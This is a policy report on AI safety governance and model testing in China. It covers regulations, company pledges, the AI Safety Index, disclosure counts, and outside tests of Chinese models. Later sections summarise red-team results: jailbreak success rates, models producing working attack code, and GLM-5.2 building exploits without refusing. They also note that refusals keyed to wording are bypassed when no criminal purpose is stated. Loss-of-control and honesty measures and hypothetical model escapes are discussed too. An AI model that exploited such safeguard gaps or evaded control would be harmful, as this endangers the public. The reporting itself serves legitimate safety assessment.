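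Chinese regulators can impose binding rules on AI companies when they choose to, as two newer regulations show. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies finalised one on AI companions, which Concordia AI covers in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The regulation bans companies from offering virtual partners or family members to minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. The regulators also weakened requirements that companies would have found hard to meet. The draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final text requires "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact.

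The other rule covers more of the development process. On April 2, 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued measures that require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees. A committee must review a project before it goes ahead, and some high-risk projects need a second review by experts. The draft had required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that exception.

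This review is the closest thing in force to a check on a frontier model before its developer builds it, and it applies even without a public launch. How well it serves that purpose depends on what the committees ask. CAICT and another standards institute plan to write the supporting standards on risk assessment and reviewers' skills. If these standards require reviewers to consider weapons or loss of control, a company would have to address those risks at the start of a project, but if they concentrate on privacy and discrimination, it could complete the review without discussing weapons or loss of control. A company may use its own committee for the first review, so the second review matters more for the riskiest work.

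### OpenClaw, from warning to standard

Chinese authorities can act quickly on AI, as they did when the agent OpenClaw spread in early 2026. The first official warning came on February 5, and two more agencies had issued warnings by late March.

The cybersecurity emergency team warned of dangers including malicious plugins, known software flaws and agents that misunderstood what the user wanted. The team later gave separate advice to ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 released a draft practice guide that covered installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw, and choosing a cloud service to run it on. The warnings also drew public attention. A topic about the state security ministry's "lobster farming" manual got more than a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency team's warning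 over 100,000 times.

The AIIA sensibly concentrated on cloud providers. A few large companies host agents for many users, so one change to their default settings protects people who never read a warning.

TC260 followed in spring 2026 with a more general 90-page report on agents, which sorted the dangers into 11 threats across an agent's perception, planning, memory and action. The report proposed eight new standards and prioritised six of them for the following one to two years. Most of it concerned near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also recommended limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which would help guard against loss of control.

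In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents that included "operational loss of control" as a risk. The agencies asked developers to get better at spotting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said that users should keep the final decision. By September China had begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world.

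Advice therefore took weeks, joint guidelines took about three months, and a mandatory standard was still being drafted after seven, which is not slow for standard-setting. The advice probably came quickly because security agencies were familiar with OpenClaw's dangers, its use was publicly visible, and the agencies needed no new legal power to publish advice. A frontier model under development meets none of these conditions. Regulators may not know that it exists, its worst abilities may be new, and advice to users would help little if the model itself was trying to escape.

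### Emergency plans and the missing AI law

On September 22, 2025, TC260 released practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which include a method for classifying, grading and responding to incidents. The guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. Some ordinary response measures, such as cutting off an agent's network access, would also apply to frontier risks, but they would be of little use against an open-weight model that criminals had already downloaded.

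Legal scholars have proposed firmer rules as part of a general AI law. Concordia AI described new proposals from two groups in spring 2026. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build, to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life. Developers would have to take measures, including early warning and emergency response, against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by failures that spread between systems. The same duties would apply to agents.

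The second group, around the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that risks shift from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI improves. It wants the law to provide for technical safety standards, warnings, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme harm. Some experts now work with both groups, which may mean the groups' proposals are converging.

An April 2026 draft law by scholars at Nanjing University has only 13 pages, while the other two groups' drafts have about 30 each, because the scholars want a short "basic law" with the details left to later regulations. The draft would ban some uses outright, including terrorism and harm to national security, and it defines high-risk activities mostly by where people use AI, such as courts, schools and hospitals. One category is defined by abilities, including automated decision-making and "social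 mobilization", but it seems to describe a powerful media platform more than a model that can write malware or escape. The two longer drafts are much more useful to someone worried about frontier risk.

None of these drafts has official standing, and the government seems in no hurry to legislate. Two articles in state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that such a law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. Geopolitechs had observed in September 2025 that the CAC was issuing few new binding rules and was keeping its influence through the annual framework instead. But in August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research on broader legislation, and news reports in November described plans for new laws.

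The argument about rigidity is partly right, since a law that fixed today's hacking benchmarks as legal thresholds would be out of date within a year. But a law could require developers to test for severe harms, report the results and admit inspectors, and leave the tests themselves to a standards body that can revise them. Regulators can also set duties at the development stage without waiting for a general law, as ten institutions did in April with the ethics committees.

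### Talks with the United States

China and the United States held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024 and made little progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted relief from American export controls.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume talks between their governments. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) noted that the summit discussion left out chip controls and attributed this partly to China's growing confidence that it could make its own chips. If so, one cause of the failure in Geneva has weakened, but it hasn't disappeared, since both the CAC's warning and the third framework list export controls among the dangers of AI. Carnegie argued in May that the United States should reject any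 bargain that traded chips for Chinese safety commitments.

The next summit, in September, produced something more definite. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The difference may mean little, though a dialogue about AI in general could avoid the subject of loss of control, which one about superintelligence would have to address.

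An incident channel could reduce the chance that one country mistakes a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if officials know when to use it. In Lianhe Zaobao's *AI失控风险浮现 专家吁建立多层防线加强跨国合作*, Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at Tsinghua, welcomed the American proposal for a channel but said people were still working out how serious an accident must be before one country tells another. An agent that attacks a foreign power grid would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a government should report a model that escapes a test environment, does no damage and is back under control within the hour, although the other country could learn most from this kind of warning.

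The Chinese government can also share only what it knows. In an October article, Hu Naying listed better incident reporting among the things China still had to build. Until developers have to report what goes wrong inside their laboratories, officials may learn of an escape by a Chinese AI system no sooner than the Americans do.

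## Company pledges, safety frameworks and published test results

No Chinese law requires a developer to test a model for severe risks or to publish what it finds, so outsiders mostly rely on what companies choose to promise and disclose. Most of the leading developers have signed a safety pledge but have since published little that would let anyone check whether they have kept it.

### Two sets of promises

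On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the safety commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). *AI Safety in China #19* lists DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the speech-technology company iFlytek among them. A summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) adds Tencent. The signatories therefore include at least six of the nine leading developers.

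Seven months earlier, 16 companies from around the world had agreed to a similar pledge at a summit in Seoul (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) says the organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean they weren't interested. MLex (2025) reported that the British government added more companies to the list, including MiniMax, on February 7, 2025. That brought the number of Chinese signatories to three.

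The two pledges cover much of the same ground:

| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Fund dedicated safety teams; identify and reduce risks throughout development | Assign roles and enough resources; keep internal governance under review |
| Testing | Test safety and security rigorously, for example by red-teaming | Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training; red-team for severe and new threats |
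| Thresholds | Little emphasis | Define the level of severe risk that would be intolerable, and check how close a model is to it |
| Response to a bad result | Reduce the risk | Follow a process set in advance; don't develop or release the model if the risk stays above the threshold |
| Data | Strengthen data security | Nothing specific |
| Infrastructure | Secure AI software and hardware | Protect unreleased model weights from theft, including by insiders |
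| Open-source models | Take appropriate safety measures | Nothing specific |
| Openness | Be more transparent; enable outside oversight | Report publicly on how the company is keeping the pledge; give trusted bodies, such as its own government, more detail; explain what part outsiders play |
| Research | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots | Keep improving risk assessment; study risks to society |
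| Deadline | None for a published framework | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 |

Some of the wording is identical, and Singer concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one directly. The main difference is that only the Seoul commitments require companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and withhold models that exceed them. Suppose a Seoul signatory had declared it intolerable for a model to guide a novice through making a pathogen. If tests showed that a new model could do this, and no safeguard fixed the problem, the company would break its commitment by releasing the model. A company that had signed only the AIIA commitments could get the same test result, add a weak filter and release the model. It could still claim to have kept its commitments, because it had tested the model and tried to reduce the risk.

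Singer suggests that thresholds may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI, after an earlier crackdown had hurt Chinese technology companies. That may be part of the reason. But when CAICT followed up with the signatories, it cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks, which are built around thresholds, so thresholds can't have been politically unacceptable.

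In another respect the Chinese pledge is better suited to Chinese companies, because it deals with open-source models. Its weakness is the word "appropriate", since a developer might consider it appropriate to train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then publish the weights, even though users can remove the refusals with further training.

### Who checks the pledges

CAICT asked the signatories of the AIIA commitments to report by March 15, 2025, on how they were carrying them out. It asked how they organised their safety teams and what data they used to test models, and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious. However, the purpose was to collect good practices for the rest of the industry to copy, and CAICT had no binding means of enforcing the commitments.

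A revised version in July 2025 added promises to guard against frontier risks and cooperate internationally. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented it at the World AI Conference with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions. The single word *anquan* in the Chinese title becomes "Security and Safety" in the official English version. According to Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, CAICT said it would work with the signatories to carry out the promises through disclosure, testing and verification.

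CAICT has the means to check whether companies keep some of their promises. In the same month it published safety ratings for 15 models from three companies that had signed the pledge: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI reports that CAICT rated nine of the 15 as medium risk, three as low risk and one as "controllable". But CAICT usually leaves out company names, so its results rarely show whether a particular company did what it promised.

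CAICT may know much more than it publishes. If the signatories answered its questions, it has descriptions of safety teams and test methods that no outsider has seen. The Seoul pledge lets companies keep details from the public if disclosure would increase the risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, provided they share them with trusted bodies. That exception is reasonable for details such as the exact questions in a test on pathogens, but it is a poor reason to withhold the overall result.

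Companies that ignore the AIIA's 2024 pledge currently face no known penalty, but Singer suggests the pledge still carries some weight because companies have an interest in staying on good terms with the industry ministry, which guides the AIIA and includes CAICT. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an earlier voluntary pledge. These became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The 2024 pledge could also become law.

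Some promises, such as the AIIA pledge to have a dedicated safety team, would be hard to check even with more disclosure. ByteDance reportedly set up a department for AI data and safety in August 2026, at the same level as Douyin and Seed, its model-development division. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. Its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department may also work on severe risks, but its name alone is weak evidence that it does. A company could settle the question by saying how many people test for dangerous capabilities and whether they can delay a release.

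### No known company framework

In Seoul, Zhipu agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. By June 3, 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, it had not done so, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published frameworks either. Zhipu's chief executive had also publicly accepted the idea of limits in March 2024, when he signed the scientists' red lines.

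Sources conflict on whether Zhipu has published a safety framework. A 2025 table by the Future of Life Institute listed the framework as published and its implementation as under way. But the December 2025 edition of the Index found no public framework from Zhipu, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. The table entry may reflect what Zhipu told the institute, since some other entries cite companies' own survey answers. If Zhipu has a framework but hasn't made it public, it hasn't fulfilled its promise to publish one.

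MiniMax joined the Seoul list on the Friday before the Paris summit opened on Monday, so the company can hardly have expected to meet the deadline. The Index does not cover MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or StepFun. In September and October 2026, Concordia AI ran headlines about Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3, ByteDance's new department and curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi, but none about a company's safety framework. A framework from a major Chinese developer would be big news for a newsletter on AI safety in China, so probably no Chinese company had published one by the end of October.

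Chinese companies could start by adopting the Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines and improving the weaker thresholds. They would also have to say who inside the company decides whether a model has crossed a line, and what happens if the chief executive disagrees.

Foreign companies' records are also imperfect. The French company Mistral also signed in Seoul but has not published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI do have frameworks, but all except xAI have weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model comes close to a red line. One of the Index's reviewers said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

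That retreat is a good reason not to treat a framework as proof of safety. It also shows why frameworks are useful, because outsiders could compare the old text with the new one and see what the company had removed. They cannot do this for DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have no published framework.

### The AI Safety Index

For the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents, benchmark scores, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. Each could decide how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

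The three Chinese companies did badly. Anthropic, which came first, gives an idea of what the reviewers thought a developer could achieve:

| Area (number of indicators) | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms (9) | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety (4) | F | F | F | D+ |
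| Governance and accountability (4) | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing (10) | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall, out of 4.3** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

The failing grades for risk assessment matter most here. The six indicators in this area are:

- tests for dangerous capabilities
- how fully the company explains its efforts to bring those capabilities out
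- trials of how much a model helps people do harm
- independent review of the company's tests
- testing by outsiders before release
- rewards for people who report flaws

The institute found little or nothing to assess in this area for Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. No company, including the leaders, had run trials with human participants for the flagship model under review, and almost none had a truly independent review of its safety tests.

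All three companies had their best or joint-best results on current harms, a category that includes safety benchmarks and privacy. This fits the Chinese rules, which concentrate on objectionable content. One reviewer called Alibaba's benchmark results "stronger than expected" and praised the company for being open about its models' tendency to misbehave.

Zhipu and Alibaba each received a D- for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. Reviewers gave them some credit for signing relevant commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI has a published framework but received only a D, because reviewers found that nothing in it tied a dangerous test result to a decision about release. These grades are therefore a poor measure of the difference between having a framework and having none.

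The grades are also a poor measure of small changes over time. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Zhipu fell from D to D- and DeepSeek from D to F, while Alibaba stayed at D-. Over that period, the institute added two indicators and one reviewer. When it chose which companies to include, DeepSeek had no model among the ten best, and DeepSeek released its V4 model later. The grades are stronger evidence that none of the three companies improved much than that two got worse.

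Zhipu deserves credit for answering the institute's survey, which Alibaba and DeepSeek did not do. The institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers and noted that it had some arrangements for responding to incidents and for reducing threats from models in internal use. In 2025, Zhipu indicated that it was working on a plan for existential risk. It still got an F for existential safety in 2026, as did five other companies, including Meta. The highest grade in that area was a D+.

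The institute acknowledges an unavoidable weakness in the Index. Companies control most of the evidence, so a developer that does careful work in private can look the same as one that does nothing. The institute also cannot verify what companies tell it. The grades are best read as a judgment of what the companies have shown, with some allowance for what they say about themselves.

### Is this a Western yardstick?

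Chinese companies can object that foreigners are judging them by Western standards. American developers got used to writing their own safety policies because their government required so little, whereas Chinese companies have a regulator that tells them what to test and can stop them from launching. Chinese companies may therefore see little reason to publish a voluntary policy, and a company that announces its own red lines might even seem to be pre-empting the state.

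The Future of Life Institute writes in its guidance to reviewers that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different expectations from regulators. It also says it is unclear whether a company is more likely to follow its own policy or a government standard that has not yet taken effect. Official standards that are formally voluntary often work as requirements. Under the binding rules, regulators can fine companies up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and can suspend a service. The seven reviewers were not all Western; one was Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing institute that compared 22 models.

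The December 2025 edition praised China's binding rules on labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, and said they gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability than Western companies on some indicators. A review of voluntary policies alone would miss these requirements.

The argument fails for severe risks, however, because no Chinese rule does what the missing frameworks would do. According to the institute, no national regulation or standard in force explicitly deals with frontier risks or sets out how to assess them. The Index's reviewers criticised the three companies for "complete passivity" in leaving extreme risks entirely to the government.

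The supposed contrast between voluntary policies in the West and regulation in China has also weakened. The institute noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. If the law helped prompt these disclosures, it could do the same in China, where regulators have more power over developers.

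One can also judge Chinese companies by whether they have kept their own promises, which doesn't require assuming that American practice is the right model. In the AIIA commitments, companies said they would test rigorously, be more transparent and enable outside oversight. Zhipu also agreed to publish a safety framework by a set date.

### What 857 releases show

The American firm SemiAnalysis made the largest count of published test results, covering 857 models that the nine leading developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. Of these, 741 were for use in products and 116 were for research, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026).

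For each release, the researchers recorded the date, the licence and whether the weights were available. They then searched model cards (short documents that describe a model), release notes and technical reports for safety results. They counted a result only if it concerned that particular model and gave a number or a substantial finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They did not count a statement that merely said the company had trained or tested the model for safety.

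The results were:

| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Some disclosure, but no result that matched the model | 13 | 1.5% |
| Matching result, published after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Matching result, published by launch | 9 | 1.1% |

SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases. Thirty-one of the other 44, or 3.6% of all releases, had a result that met SemiAnalysis's definition. The remaining 13 presumably came with general safety claims or results for a different version of the model.

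The percentage is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted each version of a model as a separate release. AI companies often release one model in several sizes, and each size can have versions for different uses. If a company published a safety result for its main model and then released nine variants without results, it would get credit for one release out of ten. Companies also name and divide up their versions differently, so SemiAnalysis warned against using its figures to rank companies.

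The headline figure of 3.6% may make disclosure look much rarer than it is for the most important models. Excluding the 116 research models would raise the share only to 4.2%, even if all 31 results belonged to product models. Counting only flagship models could raise it much more. If each of the nine companies had released ten flagships since 2021, and every published result were for one of those 90 models, 34% of flagships would have results and 10% would have had them by launch. With 20 flagships per company, the figures would be 17% and 5%. These estimates are generous, because some of the results probably belong to smaller models, but even so it would be uncommon for a company to publish results in time for a launch.

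It also makes sense to count variants separately, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did worse than the standard V3.2 on several of the Beijing institute's measures. A safety result for the standard model would have falsely reassured Speciale's users.

The timing of safety test results matters because many Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights. Results published a month after an open-weight release may be useful to researchers, but they come too late for everyone who has already downloaded the model.

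The Indian Express reports that, according to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public results from dangerous-capability tests across cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This second finding doesn't depend on how many variants there are, and it shows the more serious gap. The 31 results that counted could be about toxicity or privacy, so even they may not cover severe risks.

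SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count doesn't show how far Chinese companies lag behind them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major launches. If someone counted every variant that American developers have released since 2021, the share with safety reports would also be lower than people might expect.

### Tests that outsiders can't see

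Chinese companies may run tests that neither the Index nor the SemiAnalysis count records. DeepSeek says in a public document about its models and training that it evaluates and red-teams its models for safety and is developing internal systems to manage risk. It also says it uses special data to bring its models closer to human values. SemiAnalysis would not count any of this because it counts only results for particular models.

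DeepSeek is also rumoured to test new models for dangerous capabilities before release without discussing the tests publicly. In *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, on the online forum LessWrong, a writer attributes this claim to at least one anonymous source. This second-hand evidence is weak, but the claim isn't implausible, since Chinese institutes have shown that they can run such tests and DeepSeek's engineers could surely do the same.

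DeepSeek has published at least one unflattering test result. According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's technical papers show that jailbreaks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that its "risk control system" had solved the problem, but China Media Project doubts this after running its own tests on DeepSeek's website. The published result is useful whether or not the system works, because businesses that download the weights can see from it that they need to build their own protections.

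Private testing would be good news, since a company that knows about a danger can at least act on it. But the many businesses and researchers who run these models themselves would not learn of the danger from unpublished tests. Before downloading a model, while they can still choose a different one, they would need to know what the company tested, how hard it tried to bring out dangerous abilities and what it found.

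## Independent tests of safeguards in Chinese models

Zhipu reported no benchmark results for GLM-5.2's safeguards or hacking ability, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Outsiders have since supplied some of these results for GLM-5.2 and its successor. Two Chinese organisations had already begun testing other companies' models for severe risks.

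### How the Risk Index works

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. It tests models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory also used some of the same tests, such as CyBench's hacking puzzles.

In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well it refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks or behaves honestly. Concordia AI combines these scores into a Risk Index, which rises as a model becomes more capable and falls as it becomes safer.

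A simplified version of the index multiplies the capability score by the share of safety that is missing, though Concordia AI's own formula may weight the scores differently. In an invented example, a model that scores 60 for capability and 80 out of 100 for safety gets 60 × 0.20 = 12. If the next version scores 80 for capability and the same for safety, its index rises by a third, to 80 × 0.20 = 16, even though the developer hasn't weakened any safeguard. To get back to 12, the developer would have to raise the safety score to 85, since 80 × 0.15 = 12.

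Unlike the Shanghai laboratory's cyber score, an index like this can stay level when a model gets better at hacking, as long as the model's safeguards improve too.

### The first results

In its first report, Concordia AI found that the highest Risk Index on record had risen over the previous year in every area:

| Area | Rise in the record index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
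| Cyber offence | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

The worst model sets the record, so a single careless release can raise it, and it won't fall however many careful releases follow. The figures therefore don't mean that a typical model became 50% more likely to escape its operators, or that Chinese models caused the rise.

Results varied among developers within each country. The index stayed low in all four areas for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, but it rose sharply in loss of control for Grok, from the American company xAI. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology. Those for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose at first and then fell in cyber offence, biology and chemistry. Capability was growing quickly across the industry at the time, so better safeguards probably caused the fall. If so, three Chinese developers improved their models' safeguards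 within about a year, although no rule on severe risks required them to.

Safeguards in Chinese models started from a low level, as did those in much of the industry. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of all models refused more than four-fifths of the requests, and 35% refused fewer than one-fifth. Concordia AI also tried 31 kinds of jailbreak, and only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, so most of the models that combined high capability with low safety were reasoning models.

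### What changed in 2026

By May 2026 the trends had split. Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

One possible reason is that refusals are easier to train. A developer can collect thousands of dangerous requests and teach a model to refuse them, but it is harder to collect examples of a model hiding a failure during a long task. Companies also have a more obvious reason to work on refusals, since a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent would cause an immediate scandal.

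The loss-of-control score is also a less direct measure of risk than the misuse scores. Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning, because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. In the first report, only four models scored above 80 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. But a model that lies in a test may still be unable to copy itself to another computer, so a poor score justifies a closer look but doesn't mean that an escape is near.

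Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on July 19. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The announced rise is far larger than any in the first report.

Part of the increase is probably real. In April 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded some of its largest jumps ever in hacking ability, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a new version of a test can also change the index when the model hasn't changed. In the simplified example, if a harder set of jailbreaks cut the newer model's safety score from 80 to 40, its index would rise from 16 to 48.

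Evaluators have good reasons to change their tests. The best model in the first report had already scored 91.7 out of 100 on a test of exploiting software flaws, which left little room to measure further progress. But comparing a 2025 index with a version 2.0 index can't show how much of the increase comes from the new tests and how much from newer models. Running older models through the new version would separate the two. If their indices also rise severalfold, most of the increase comes from the tests, and if they stay the same, it comes from the newer models. The May finding about diverging trends is easier to interpret because it doesn't span the change of version.

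### CAICT's coding tests

CAICT found some of the weakest safeguards in models that write computer code. Of the 15 open-source models it rated in July 2025, two came out as high risk, on top of the 13 with lower ratings. It published the full results that November. According to Concordia AI, they included these findings:

- People without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
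- In 9.5% of cases, the code could do real harm without any changes.
- Models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- When testers asked for malicious changes to existing code, models resisted 53.7% of the time.

The 9.5% figure is probably the best guide to what a complete novice could do alone, since a novice can't easily repair code that almost works. But the novice could ask another model to repair it, so the true risk may be somewhat higher.

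All 15 models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, so these results do not show whether American coding models would have done better. In September 2026, a senior official at the internet regulator suggested that foreign criticism was an attempt to discredit Chinese technology. The results make such criticism harder to dismiss, because a Chinese state body had found serious weaknesses in Chinese models a year earlier.

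CAICT has also tested reasoning models. ChinAI reports that one Chinese model from 2025, which CAICT did not name, gave three times as many harmful answers when testers tried to induce them. How much this matters depends on the starting rate, since a rise from 1% to 3% would be much less serious than one from 20% to 60%. In a joint test with Ant Group, CAICT found that 6% of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning touched on "sensitive categories", which it treated as a new kind of content risk.

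CAICT acknowledged that foreign tests tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT's own coding tests are an exception. It scheduled another round of testing for June and July 2026. If the results name the companies, they could show whether the same three have improved.

### The British cyber tests

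Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Their difficulty ranges from suitable for someone with a general technical background to suitable for an expert with ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

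The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One has about 20 machines and requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far V4-Pro lags on long attacks.

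A successful attack on these networks would not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company, because the networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

AISI was measuring V4-Pro's abilities, but it also found that the model's safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), but these refusals did not stop the testing.

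A full attempt on one of the networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can't afford the best model may get similar results from many cheap attempts with a weaker one.

### When GLM-5.2 refuses

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after the model's release. Like AISI, it found the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI's safeguard tests were more detailed than AISI's and gave two very different results for cyberattacks.

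The testers first asked 30 questions with an obviously malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as how to carry out sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It also resisted 30 publicly known jailbreaks fairly well. These jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed and therefore less useful to an attacker.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten longer tasks that each required it to act as an agent and turn a known software flaw into a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). The model never refused, though each task could run to 300 turns.

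Both results make sense if the model reacts mainly to how a request is worded. Security researchers write exploits for legitimate reasons, so a task without a stated criminal purpose may look like ordinary work. A developer can't simply make a model refuse all such work, because defenders need it. But criminals have no reason to state their purpose, so a safeguard that relies on them doing so will mostly stop careless people.

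GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how fully. It did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results are evidence of weak refusals, not of an ability to help someone make a weapon.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either legitimate research or harm. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

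SaferAI and CAISI used different tasks, so SaferAI's result does not contradict CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refuses most malicious cyber requests. SaferAI's cyber result agrees with CAISI's on exploit development, where GLM-5.2 also refused nothing. Both sets of tests fit the claim that GLM-5.2 refuses little that could pass as professional work, but CAISI's finding rules out the broader claim that it refuses nothing.

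Opus 4.7's refusals make the model harder to misuse, but they may also make it useless to companies that want to test their own defences, and some of those companies will turn to GLM-5.2.

Private firms rated GLM-5.2 more highly than either government did. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found it as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI found it well behind the strongest American models at building exploits and solving hacking puzzles. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so both assessments may be right. A consultant at another security firm told Axios that much of the AI-written malware researchers have found in real attacks still isn't very good.

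### GLM-5.3

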